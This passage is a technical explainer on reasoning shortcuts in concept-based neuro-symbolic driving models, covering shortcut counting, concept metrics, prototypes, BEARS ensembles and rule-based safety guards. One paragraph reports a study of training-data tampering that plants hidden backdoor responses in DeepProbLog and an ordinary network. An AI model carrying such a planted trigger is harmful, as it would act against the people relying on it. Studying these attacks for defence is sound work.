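Supervising the rule means training the last step on the true digits and the correct answers. This had no effect while the concepts were wrong, and correct concepts alone brought the score only to 0.40. The model handled the missing pairs well only with both correct concepts and rule supervision. For driving, this supports writing the formula by hand, as long as the formula is right, because the network can then get only the concepts wrong. In designs that pass named concepts to a learned planner, such as Motional's CW-Net, the planner can also get the rule wrong, so accurate concepts don't show that it uses them correctly.

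## Testing and improving the learned concepts

A car can stop every time it should without recognising pedestrians, so a developer has to test the concepts separately from the actions. Before training, the developer counts the shortcuts that the formula and the data allow. After training, the developer checks the network's concept predictions against annotated images, identifies which concepts it confuses, and tries rules that treat those concepts differently.

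### Counting shortcuts before training

The program countrss, which Bortolotti and colleagues supply with rsbench, counts possible concept mappings by solving a logic problem. It represents each mapping as a matrix of zeros and ones that records which predicted value goes with which true value. It then builds a formula that a matrix satisfies only if the predicted concepts lead to the right action in every kind of training scene. A solver counts the matrices that satisfy the formula, or estimates the number when the task is large. If there is more than one, shortcuts exist.

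The published counts for three concepts are consistent with 384 candidate mappings. There are six ways to pair the three names with the three real things, and for each pair the network can copy the true value, reverse it, always output true, or always output false (6 × 4³ = 384). Suppose the label records whether an odd number of concepts is true. With complete data, 24 mappings still give the correct labels, because the network can use any of the six pairings and reverse either none or two of the concepts. With a single training example, 192 do.

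At the crossing, the same reasoning gives 32 candidates. How many survive depends on the data:

| Training data | Error-free mappings |
|---|---|
| Action labels only, and pedestrians appear only at red lights | 4 |
| The same, plus scenes with a pedestrian and no red light | 2 |
| The same, plus one image of a red light without a pedestrian, with its concepts annotated | 1 |

The extra scenes, which need only action labels, rule out the two mappings that ignore pedestrians. The annotated image then determines which name belongs to which object.

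These counts apply only to networks that read each concept separately. If a network can combine everything in the image, the crossing has 27 error-free mappings even with complete data. Marconato and colleagues note in their survey that, on realistic tasks, such cases are far too large for current solvers. A count above one is a warning for any network, but a count of one is reassuring only if the network reads the concepts separately. A team can run the program on its own formula and the list of scenes it plans to record.

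The survey also describes a 2026 procedure by Takemura and colleagues that checks whether any shortcut exists, without counting them. One necessary condition for having no shortcuts is that swapping two concept values never turns one valid mapping into another, which is easy to check by hand. The crossing rule fails this test because *pedestrian* and *red* are interchangeable in it, and more action labels under the same rule can't fix that.

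### Measuring the concepts after training

Once the network is trained, someone has to annotate a sample of images with every concept that is true, not only the reason for the action. The existing BDD-OIA labels are a poor substitute because they can omit true concepts that didn't determine the action. *Right for the Right Reasons*, by Luca Andolfi and Eleonora Giunchiglia, shows two frames with people crossing in front of the car. Only one has the pedestrian label, because in the other the car was stopping for a red light.

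Suppose a team annotates 100 images of crossings and tests a network that reports every pedestrian as a red light. The rows of this confusion matrix are the true scenes, and the columns are the network's descriptions:

| True scene | Neither | Red light only | Pedestrian only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light only | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
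| Both | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The car goes in the 40 images where it may go and stops in the other 60, so its action accuracy is 100%. The network misses the pedestrians in all 30 images that contain them, so pedestrian recall is zero. The red-light concept has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.8. The mean concept F1 is 0.4, but 75% of concept values are correct, which makes the network seem much better at recognizing the concepts than it is.

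Accuracy is even more misleading on BDD-OIA, where most concepts are rare. By Andolfi and Giunchiglia's label counts, a program that never reports a concept would get about 88% of the values right. Recall for each dangerous concept is more useful, but it takes many images to measure well. If a network finds all 300 pedestrians in a test set, the team can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians in similar scenes. Pedestrian labels are rare in BDD-OIA, so the team has to look for suitable images instead of drawing them at random.

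Concept collapse measures how far a network merges different scenes into the same description:

collapse = 1 − p/m

where p is the number of different descriptions that the network uses and m is the number that occur in the test, whether true or predicted. In the example, the network uses two of four descriptions, so collapse is 0.5. If it had swapped the two names instead, it would have used all four and collapse would be zero, although the mean concept F1 would be only 0.29. Random errors also lower collapse, because they create new descriptions. In the SDD-OIA experiment by Bortolotti and colleagues, the network on top of CLIP had the lowest collapse of the five models (0.23) and also the lowest concept F1.

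A matrix for all 21 BDD-OIA concepts would be too large to read, so a separate matrix for each pair of concepts that lead to the same action is more practical. The six reasons to stop give 15 pairs, and those that include pedestrians or cyclists matter most.

The team should then run the same network with a formula that separates the two concepts. Under the emergency rule, stop ⇔ pedestrian, the network in the table gets only 70 of the 100 images right, and all 30 errors are images with a person on the road. This test needs only the correct action under the new rule, so it takes less work than annotating every concept. It also measures the harm directly, since it ignores confusions that don't affect the action.

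Without annotations, a developer can train several networks from different random starting points and compare their concepts. If two networks predict the same actions but assign different concepts to the same scene, at least one has learned the wrong concepts. Agreement is only weak evidence that the concepts are correct, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

### What each remedy changes

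The crossing example also shows how much each remedy can achieve in principle. The table is based on the assumptions that all four kinds of scene occur in training and that annotating one kind of scene fixes the network's description of that kind everywhere. The second assumption is optimistic.

| Remedy | What it changes | Error-free mappings |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27 |
| Annotate one, two or all three kinds of *stop* scene | training objective | 9, 3 or 1 |
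| Train on the emergency rule as well | formula | 4 |
| Reconstruct the image from the concepts | training objective | 6 |
| Emergency rule and reconstruction together | formula and objective | 2 |
| Read each concept separately | possible mappings | 1, or 2 if the names can be swapped |
| Entropy term | training objective | no guaranteed reduction |

Concept supervision is the most direct remedy, but as the table shows, a flexible network can match the annotations it has and still mislabel combinations of concepts that weren't annotated. In the worst case, someone has to annotate every combination, which is impossible with 21 concepts. Incomplete annotations, such as BDD-OIA's, can also teach the network the wrong concept.

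An extra task helps if it separates concepts that the original rule treats alike. In an example with handwritten digits from Marconato and colleagues, learning both the sum of two digits and which one is larger still leaves a shortcut, but learning the sum and the product leaves none. The emergency rule separates pedestrians from red lights, and the three shortcuts that remain are harmless under both rules. But someone has to label ordinary dashcam images with what an ambulance should do, and many pairs of concepts have no natural second task. For example, no ordinary traffic rule distinguishes a parked car in the lane from a fallen tree.

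Adding facts to the formula requires no extra labels. The survey suggests adding red ⇒ ¬green, because a pedestrian can appear at a green light but a red light cannot. A network that mistakes such a pedestrian for a red light would violate this constraint if it also predicted the green light. Under the repaired BDD-OIA rules, however, the network can avoid the violation by not predicting the green light, since *green* never changes the action.

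Reconstruction, in which a second network rebuilds the image from the concepts, makes sense for digits, where the concept determines most of the image. On a street, a 20-by-20-pixel traffic light covers about 0.04% of a BDD-OIA frame. Leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error, while the buildings and the weather, which no concept describes, account for most of that error.

In street scenes, giving each concept its own network is not enough to ensure that each is recognized separately. Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave DeepProbLog one network for each of the 21 concepts in BDD-OIA, but its concept F1 was still only 0.08. This is probably because all 21 networks received the same summary of the whole scene, so the pedestrian network could still respond to red lights. An object detector can first crop out each pedestrian and traffic light, but it cannot crop out a concept like "clear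 road", which is not an object.

Entropy terms take little compute and need no annotations, but they reward the network most for reporting a true-or-false concept in half of all images. Eight of the 21 BDD-OIA concepts occur in less than 3% of the training frames, so the term encourages the network to report these concepts when they are absent.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared several remedies on the digit sums with gaps in the training data. The table gives the concept F1:

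| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy term | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Annotations for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy term and annotations | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

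Combining remedies can work even when each fails alone, though the same combination worked for two predictors and not for the third. Results on digits are also weak evidence of how well a remedy works on street scenes. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues rate four remedies on BDD-OIA: concept supervision, prototypes, entropy terms and the pseudo-labels of abductive learning. None of the four prevents all shortcuts on that dataset.

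### Prototypes from a few labelled images

Prototypes are meant to get most of the benefit of concept supervision from very few annotations. The method has four steps:

1. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions.
2. For each value of a concept, the program averages the points of a few labelled images. The average is the prototype.
3. A new image gets a probability for each value according to how close its point is to each prototype.
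4. Training rewards the network for classifying the other labelled images correctly, and for predicting actions that match the labels of all the remaining images under the formula.

The probability in step 3 is proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the distance to the prototype. If an image has a squared distance of 1 from the "pedestrian" prototype and 3 from the "no pedestrian" prototype, the probability of a pedestrian is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or about 0.88.

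Andolfi and Giunchiglia argue that this protects against shortcuts because the formula mainly moves an unlabelled image relative to prototypes that are already close. For image point z, concept probabilities y_c and prototypes c_c, they derive the gradient

∇L = 2 · Σ (∂L/∂y_c) · y_c · (c_c − m)

where L is the penalty from the formula and m is the average of the prototypes weighted by their probabilities. An ordinary network with a softmax output layer has a gradient of the same form, with learned weights in place of the prototypes. The advantage therefore probably comes from the anchoring: the prototypes have to stay at the average of the labelled images, whereas ordinary weights can drift to wherever the actions come out right.

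They also prove that one labelled example per concept can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as annotating every image, provided that all images with the same concept value end up closest to the same prototype. This assumption is reasonable for the digit 7 but much less so for "pedestrian on the road", which covers a child half hidden by a van, a distant group at dusk and a man pushing a bicycle.

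### Prototypes on BDD-OIA

Andolfi and Giunchiglia used 126 images annotated for all 21 concepts in the BDD-OIA test, less than 1% of the training set. Their appendix instead describes about 200 examples for each concept, more than 85% of them negative, but 126 images can't provide that many without repetition. All other training images had only action labels. The predictor was DeepProbLog with a separate network for each concept, and they ran every version ten times.

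| Version | Concept F1 | Collapse | Action F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept labels | 0.08 ± 0.13 | 0.82 ± 0.13 | 0.61 ± 0.04 |
| Concept labels used before training | 0.05 ± 0.13 | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.52 ± 0.07 |
| Concept labels used before each round of training | 0.05 ± 0.13 | 0.82 ± 0.07 | 0.46 ± 0.10 |
| Concept labels used during training | 0.11 ± 0.17 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.53 ± 0.05 |
| Concept labels used before and during training | 0.10 ± 0.16 | 0.52 ± 0.11 | 0.51 ± 0.04 |
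| Prototypes | 0.16 ± 0.15 | 0.35 ± 0.11 | 0.41 ± 0.08 |

The prototypes doubled the concept F1 and cut collapse by more than half. The drop in collapse is much larger than the variation between runs, but the gain in concept F1 is less certain. If the ± figures show the spread across the ten runs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06, so a gain of 0.08 could be chance.

The result is poor in absolute terms. The concept F1 is below the 0.20 that a model would score by reporting every concept in every image, and the action F1 fell from 0.61 to 0.41, below the 0.55 it would score by permitting every action. The lower collapse therefore shows that the network's descriptions became more varied, but not that they were correct. The baseline's concept F1 of 0.08 is also far below the 0.34 that Marconato and colleagues report for DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA in the BEARS paper, so scores from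 the two papers shouldn't be compared.

The labels may be part of the cause. If an annotator left out a pedestrian because the light was red, that image helps form the "no pedestrian" prototype, and each such error matters because there are so few images. The paper's concept counts also seem to use the older and probably wrong list of names. If the training code used that list too, the turning rules would have contradicted many of the annotations.

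They also found that the ordinary predictor's concepts became much worse as they added more images with only action labels, even though it also trained on the concept-annotated images. The prototypes stayed stable. A team using an ordinary predictor can therefore undo some of the benefit of its concept annotations by adding cheap action labels.

Leaving a concept value without labelled examples also makes the learned concepts less accurate. On a task with coloured shapes, the concept F1 of DeepProbLog with prototypes fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one value had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none. A true-or-false concept needs examples of both values, so the team has to find images of even the rarest values.

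### Making the model unsure when the data are ambiguous

A different approach is to accept that the data don't determine the concepts, and to make the model's probabilities reflect this uncertainty. If a network can't distinguish pedestrians from red lights, giving each a probability of 0.5 is better than giving the wrong one a probability near 1.

A single network that treats the concepts as independent can't do this without making its predictions worse. If it gives *pedestrian* and *red* a probability of 0.5 each, it also gives a probability of 0.25 to the scene with neither, in which the car may go. For an image labelled *stop*, training penalises that 0.25 and pushes the network towards certainty about at least one of the two concepts.

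BEARS avoids this by averaging the predictions of several concept extractors. Suppose one extractor labels both red lights and pedestrians as red lights, and another labels both as pedestrians. Each gives *stop* a probability of 1, so the average does too. But for an image of a pedestrian, the average gives *pedestrian* a probability of only 0.5. Under the emergency rule, the first extractor alone would let the ambulance drive on, whereas the average gives *stop* a probability of 0.5, so the ambulance would stop if the decision threshold were cautious.

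The members have to disagree for this to work, so Marconato and colleagues train them one after another. Member t maximises

log p_t(y | x) + γ₁ · KL(p_t ‖ average of members 1 to t) + γ₂ · H(p_t)

The first term rewards the right action. KL measures how much the member's concept predictions differ from the average, and H measures how uncertain those predictions are. The developer chooses the weights γ₁ and γ₂. Five to ten members were enough in the experiments, and training time grows in proportion to the number of members.

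They evaluated the result by expected calibration error. This sorts predictions by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of predictions that were right. A model that is 90% sure and right 90% of the time has an error of zero. The results on BDD-OIA, with DeepProbLog as the predictor, were:

| Method | All concepts | Forward and stop | Right turn | Left turn |
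|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| BEARS | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

On its own, DeepProbLog assigned near-certain confidence to descriptions that were usually wrong. Standard methods for reducing overconfidence hardly helped, and an ordinary ensemble helped only a little, probably because its members were not trained to learn different shortcuts. BEARS did best in every column, but its error for all concepts together was still 0.58, so its confidence in a complete description of the scene is unreliable.

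A well-calibrated model can still fail to detect a concept. If a concept is true in 1% of images, a model that always gives it a probability of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but never detects it. This may partly explain the very low calibration error for left turns, because many of the left-turn concepts are rare. Developers should therefore report recall alongside calibration.

Diffusion-based predictors are meant to represent the same kind of uncertainty with a single model. The main example is NeSyDM (van Krieken et al., 2026), which the survey by Marconato and colleagues lists with BEARS as a method that needs no concept annotations. A diffusion model starts with all concepts hidden and fills them in over several steps, each based on what it has already filled in. For an image labelled *stop*, it could choose *pedestrian* in half of its attempts and *red* in the other half, but always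 choose at least one. Repeating the process shows how uncertain the model is. A car would have to run the model several times per image, whereas an ensemble can save time by running its members in parallel. The BDD-OIA results above are for ensembles, so they don't show how well calibrated a diffusion model would be on streets.

### Letting uncertainty choose the annotations

A program can also rank unlabelled images by how unsure the model is about their concepts, so that people can annotate the most uncertain ones. They can annotate the whole scene or answer only the question the model is least sure about, such as whether there is a pedestrian.

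Marconato and colleagues tested this in the BEARS paper with images of coloured shapes. They started from ten annotated red squares and used each method to choose which further annotations to request. With BEARS, concept accuracy rose above 90% after 50 requests. It levelled off at about 75% both with random selection and with selection by the uncertainty of DeepProbLog alone. DeepProbLog was confident about its mistakes, so its uncertainty was a poor guide to which annotations were needed.

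They didn't repeat the experiment on BDD-OIA, and street images add two difficulties. First, a model is also unsure about dark or blurred images, where an annotator can't see the answer either. Second, the method chooses only from images the team already has. If pedestrians in the recordings always appear at red lights, ranking the images can't turn up a pedestrian at a crossing without a red light.

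### Do pretrained vision-language models remove the problem?

A model trained on huge numbers of captioned images already associates the word "pedestrian" with pictures of people. This may make shortcuts unnecessary, depending on how the team uses the model.

Giving a predictor a pretrained model's internal features isn't enough to make it learn the intended concepts. The BDD-OIA predictors that Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested received features from an object detector trained on everyday objects and driving scenes. Those features very likely distinguished people from traffic lights, but training on actions didn't require the predictor to use that difference. The same problem appeared with CLIP, an early vision-language model. In Bortolotti and colleagues' task with coloured shapes, a small network using CLIP's features had a label F1 of 0.99 but an estimated concept F1 of 0.32. CLIP also shrinks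 every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so a pedestrian 40 pixels wide in a BDD-OIA frame would become seven pixels wide.

A more promising approach is to ask a vision-language model directly whether there is a pedestrian on the road. The answer then gets its meaning from language rather than from the action label, so the model isn't rewarded for calling a pedestrian a red light. It can still make ordinary mistakes. Marconato and colleagues warn in their survey that such models can get even basic concepts wrong and that the models' annotations can add substantial noise. The studies they cite for this are from 2025, and current models are probably better.

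Defining the concepts is likely to cause more trouble than recognizing them. If the model counts people on the pavement as *person*, the rule stops the car on almost every busy street. The team has to put the definition into the question, for example by asking whether anyone is in the car's lane or about to enter it, and then check the answers against human annotations.

Further training can also bring the shortcut back. If the team starts with good concepts and then trains the whole system on action labels, the action score doesn't penalize confusing *pedestrian* with *red*. Keeping the concept model fixed prevents this, but it also preserves the model's existing mistakes.

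### Spending a limited annotation budget

Suppose a team can afford complete concept annotations for 1,000 images. A sensible order would be:

1. Before annotating anything, repair the formula, count the shortcuts, and collect scenes in which concepts with the same action occur apart. These scenes need only action labels, and they remove shortcuts that no test on the old recordings would reveal.
2. Annotate 400 images for testing only, at least 300 of them with a pedestrian on the road, and many of those without a red light.
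3. Test an existing detector or vision-language model on these images. Where it is good enough, use its concepts and keep them fixed.
4. For the remaining concepts, train a small ensemble and annotate about 500 images in batches, choosing those where the members disagree about something dangerous.
5. Use the last 100 annotations for a fresh test, because the team has by then made many decisions based on the first one.

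The team tests the concepts before training because it can't otherwise tell whether a remedy has worked. It tries the existing model before the ensemble because the existing model may make most of the annotation unnecessary. This matters most for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, which appear often in the training data of general-purpose models. Concepts such as "the car can follow the vehicle ahead" are specific to the formula and will probably need the team's own labels.

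Prototypes are worth trying in the fourth step because they use the same annotations, but the BDD-OIA results don't justify relying on them. An entropy term is also easy to try. Reconstruction is the least promising of the three for street scenes.

If pedestrian recall is still too low, the team shouldn't try to fix this by collecting more action labels for the same kinds of scene. Those labels can't separate concepts that the rule treats alike, and in Andolfi and Giunchiglia's experiment they made the ordinary predictor's concepts worse. Until recall improves, a separate pedestrian detector should be able to stop the car even when the formula permits it to continue.

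## What rule compliance guarantees on the road

A predictor with a hard constraint guarantees that its action agrees with its own description of the scene. It does not guarantee that the description agrees with the road. With g again for the true concepts, c for the predicted ones and β(c) for the action that the formula assigns to c, the guarantee is that, for every image,

predicted action = β(c)

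If the formula states the traffic rules correctly, the action they require is β(g). The car takes this action whenever the network's description is right. It also does so when an error makes no difference, for example when the network classifies a cyclist as a pedestrian and the car has to stop for either. The share of wrong actions therefore can't exceed the share of wrong descriptions, and it can be much smaller.

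A car that meets this guarantee can still be dangerous in three ways. The network can misread a concept on the list, the scene can contain something the list leaves out, or the car can carry out a permitted action along an unsafe path or at an unsafe speed.

### A detector that misses 2% of pedestrians

The numbers in this example are invented. A car uses the crossing rule, K = (pedestrian ∨ red) ⇔ stop, as a hard constraint. Its detector never misses a red light and never reports a pedestrian who isn't there, but it misses 2% of the pedestrians who are. A team tests it on 10,000 scenes:

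| Scene | Number | Pedestrian missed | Wrongly permitted to go | Prediction satisfies K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, no red light | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Pedestrian and red light | 500 | 10 | 0 | 500 |
| Red light only | 3,000 | – | 0 | 3,000 |
| Neither | 5,500 | – | 0 | 5,500 |

Formula satisfaction is 100% and action accuracy is 99.8%, but the car may drive on in 20 (2%) of the 1,000 scenes where a pedestrian is the only reason to stop. The other ten misses don't show up in action accuracy because the car stops for the red light anyway.

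The 2% assumes that misses are spread evenly. If the detector fails mainly on people in dark clothing at crossings with neither street lighting nor traffic lights, all 30 misses could fall in the first row. The rate there would then rise to 3%, with overall recall unchanged.

A moving car also takes many images of the same person. Misses in these images are not independent, because the coat and the darkness are the same in each one. Calculating the chance of missing someone in five images in a row as 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion, therefore understates it. The developer has to count missed people instead of missed images. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one person in 10,000, the developer has to test it on about 30,000 different people without a single miss.

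### When the network misreads a listed concept

With 21 concepts to recognise, even a small error rate on each can leave few scene descriptions fully correct. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* tested a vision-language model on SDD-OIA, the synthetic street scenes. The model only had to recognise the concepts, and a compiled version of the rules derived the actions exactly. Without further training, the model never got all 21 concepts right. After training on the concept labels, it did so in 37.33% of ordinary test images and in 31.92% of 1,000 images showing combinations of actions held out of training.

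These scores look worse than they are because one wrong concept makes the whole description count as wrong. If errors were independent, 95.4% accuracy on each concept would produce the first figure and 94.7% the second. By the same calculation, a detector with 95% accuracy per concept still gets part of the description wrong in about two scenes in three. Many of those errors won't change the action, but the formula can't be used to identify the ones that do. The model was Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, which is well behind current models, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a new system would score.

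The change in conditions was also mild, because the unfamiliar images contained new combinations of permitted actions, not fog, darkness or a dirty lens. Changes in appearance lowered accuracy on the paper's simpler tasks. A trained model with an exact rule was right in 100% of cases on coloured shapes like those in its training data, but in 80.6% when the shapes were new. On sums of handwritten numbers, rotating each digit by ten degrees reduced accuracy from 84.5% to 72.5%. The rules did not change, and the loss came entirely from recognition.

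Another of the paper's experiments isolates this effect by flipping each of the true concepts at random with a chosen probability, then applying the exact rules to the result. Every action was correct with no flips, and accuracy fell as the number of flips rose. An exact inference layer adds no errors of its own, but it cannot detect errors in its input.

The formula gives limited protection against deliberate interference too. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network on SDD-OIA after tampering with the training data in four different ways to plant a hidden response. The table shows how often the planted response appeared, as a range over the four ways:

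| Planted response | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and stop together | 42% to 100% | 0% |
| Forward | 51% to 98% | 59% to 97% |
| Stop | 52% to 98% | 48% to 98% |

The rules blocked the contradictory output completely, since no description of a scene leads to it. They gave almost no protection against *forward* on its own, because many descriptions lead to it and a corrupted concept extractor needs to report only one of them. The formula gives the same result for a false report of a clear road whether the cause is bad weather, a reasoning shortcut or sabotage.

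### When the scene contains something outside the list

A formula gives the same action for any two scenes with the same values for its listed concepts. If the list has no concept for floodwater, the formula doesn't distinguish a flooded street with no obstacles or red lights from a dry one, and the car may go. Identifying every listed concept correctly wouldn't prevent this.

BDD-OIA's catch-all obstacle concept, *other*, is a partial remedy. A network learns this concept from examples, so one trained on images of bins and fallen branches may not apply it to a sofa. Some reasons to stop also aren't obstacles, such as smoke, a siren or a lane that is empty because it is closed.

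Engineers can keep adding concepts, and they should for known hazards. But each new concept needs labelled images and doubles the number of possible descriptions, and the list still covers only what someone has thought of.

A sensor covers more hazards if it doesn't have to identify objects. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer that brakes for any solid object that radar detects near the planned path, whether or not the camera system recognises it. In two of the paper's simulated examples, the driving network accelerated, once towards an unfamiliar object and once towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the safety layer corrected the command both times. If the check weren't limited to the planned path, the car would also stop on bends for parked cars that are straight ahead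 but not in its way.

Radar can't settle questions of permission, however. A closed lane with nothing in it returns no echo.

Developers could instead make the car stop whenever a scene looks unlike its training data, but even a low rate of false alarms would make it brake often. At ten images per second, a false alarm on one image in 1,000 would brake the car every 100 seconds on average. Braking only after several alarms in a row would reduce false braking, but the car would react later to a real hazard.

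### When a permitted action is not a safe one

*Forward* has no speed and no path. Suppose a child is standing at the kerb 12 metres ahead and the road is clear, so the car may go. If the car can brake at 6 m/s², the highest speed from which it can stop in that distance is

v = √(2 × 6 × 12) = 12 m/s

or about 43 km/h, ignoring the time it takes to react. The predictor gives the same permission at 30 km/h and at 60 km/h, although only the slower car could stop if the child stepped out.

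Something after the predictor has to choose the speed and the path. Researchers have tried applying rules at three different points in that process:

| Where the rules act | When they apply | How the car can still break them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | before the car drives | the network hasn't fully learned them |
| The planner's decision | several times per second | the path departs from the decision |
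| The final command | before every command | the limits are wrong for the situation |

A hazard that perception misses can defeat the rules at any of these points.

### Training on Highway Code checks

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, used rules only as a training signal. They wrote three checks based on the United Kingdom's Highway Code, covering speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. Their driving model, which turns an image and the car's state into throttle and steering, first learned to imitate an automated driver in the CARLA simulator. In a second stage, the model tried four actions for each image. A program projected where each would take the car and scored it by

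reward = rule score − squared distance from the expert's action

The rule score is essentially the average over the checks that apply, with +1 for a pass and −1 for a violation.

On about 3,600 test images, the best version of this training raised the overall pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6%. The scores for the separate checks are more informative. Each score counts only the cases where its check applies, and ranges from −1 (every case fails) to +1 (every case passes).

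| Check | After imitation only | After training on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Giving way | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Before the second stage, the model failed to slow down every time it had to give way, yet its overall pass rate was 92.9%. An overall compliance figure can hide complete failure on a rule that rarely applies. Training on the rules taught the model what imitation had not: it fixed this failure and raised compliance with the speed check on icy roads from 43.6% to 100%. Following distance barely improved, and its score of 0.80 means the car was still too close in about one case in ten.

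Passing a check guarantees less than the check's name implies. The car passes the give-way check if it starts to slow down, even if it would not stop in time. For following distance, the program multiplies a basic stopping distance by the largest of several factors, such as those for a wet road and for poor visibility. Fog on a wet road therefore requires no more distance than the condition with the larger factor would require alone. The developers chose this method, and it does not come from the Highway Code.

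The evaluation also has the same weakness as the invented example. A separate vision-language model is used to determine which checks apply to each image. If it misses a pedestrian at a crossing, the give-way check may not activate, and driving on then doesn't count as a violation. The score of 1.00 therefore covers only the people this model detected. CARLA records what is actually in each scene, so the same test could be scored against all the pedestrians present.

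Nothing enforces the rules after training. In the test, the model also chose actions for recorded images instead of driving, so the experiment doesn't show whether small errors would build up along a route.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used rules in training in another way. It recorded how three rule-based planners reached their decisions in simulation and trained a model to write out similar reasoning before its path. With eight cameras, the share of paths that strayed too far from the planner's fell from 10.13% to 5.99%. This is good evidence that the reasoning helps a model imitate a planner. However, nothing forces the model's path to follow from the reasoning it writes, whereas the planner's reasoning determined its path.

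### A logic solver inside the planner

Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*, kept the rules active during driving. Their system, NS-Plan, works in five steps:

1. A perception network lists facts about the scene, such as each object's type, distance and speed.
2. A language model suggests three to six rules for that scene.
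3. A logic solver combines them with fixed safety rules and picks one action, such as "yield", and one target speed, such as "slow".
4. The decision guides the network that draws the path and adjusts the starting speed of a simple model of the car's motion.
5. The network adds a learned correction to the path.

The last step limits the guarantee. The final path is

path = path from the motion model + λ · tanh(learned correction)

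where tanh keeps the correction within a fixed range set by λ. The correction comes after the solver's decision, and the design has no later step that checks the path against it. An engineer can look up why the solver chose "yield", but can't conclude from this that the car yielded.

The solver's ranking also puts emergencies first, general caution second, and legal compliance and efficiency together last. This is sensible when a car has to cross a line to avoid a crash, but it means that a logically correct decision can be illegal.

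The main test used 6,019 validation samples from nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. For each sample, the system planned three seconds ahead, and a program checked whether the planned path would have overlapped with another road user's recorded position.

| Collision rate | MomAD (the system it builds on) | NS-Plan |
|---|---|---|
| At 1 second | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| At 2 seconds | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| At 3 seconds | 0.22% | 0.14% |
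| Average | 0.09% | 0.07% |

The average fell, but the rate rose at one second, when a car has the least time to recover. Wei and AbdAlmageed attribute this to a trade-off between coherent plans and quick reactions. The differences are small, and an older system, SparseDrive, averaged 0.08%. On a harder subset with many turns, the drop was much larger, from 0.32% to 0.07%.

The solver doesn't seem to have made the plans safer by itself. When Wei and AbdAlmageed added only the solver to MomAD, the average collision rate rose from 0.09% to 0.11%. Adding only the motion model had the same effect, while adding both lowered the rate to 0.08% in that experiment. The solver alone did bring the plans closer to what the human drivers did, even though it didn't reduce collisions.

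A test in which the system drives is more informative than one on recorded data, because recorded road users can't react to the car. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, NS-Plan failed on almost four routes in five. Its success rate was 21.82%, compared with 18.11% for the older system, MomAD.

The language model is also slow, taking about a second per image. In the driving test, it therefore refreshed its rules only every 1.5 seconds of simulated time, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres. The solver runs ten times per second and uses new facts immediately, but it applies rules that the language model generated for a slightly older scene.

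### A guard on the controls

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues place their rules between a finished driving system, TFv6, and the car's controls. TFv6 proposes a steering command and a value between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle). Five rules limit what the car may do, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. A guard then replaces the proposal with the closest command that stays within all these limits.

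Each rule limits only one of the two controls, so this correction is simple. If the pedestrian rule allows u to be at most −0.4 and the red-light rule allows at most 0.1, the stricter limit applies. When TFv6 outputs u = 0.6, the correction lowers it to −0.4. An investigator can see afterwards that the pedestrian rule caused the braking.

Most of the limits come from the stopping formula used in the example of the child at the kerb. The guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could stop before the hazard and compares it with the current speed. The rules therefore depend on distances and speeds, which a true-or-false permission leaves out.

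The guard was tested on Fail2Drive, which has 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard, one with familiar objects and the other with unfamiliar ones. The system drove each route three times.

| Result (% except driving score) | TFv6 | TFv6 with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success, familiar routes | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| Success, unfamiliar routes | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| Driving score, familiar routes | 90.2 | 86.7 |
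| Driving score, unfamiliar routes | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Runs with a pedestrian collision | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Runs with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| Runs with a vehicle collision | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Runs in which the car drove too slowly | 72.3 | 92.0 |

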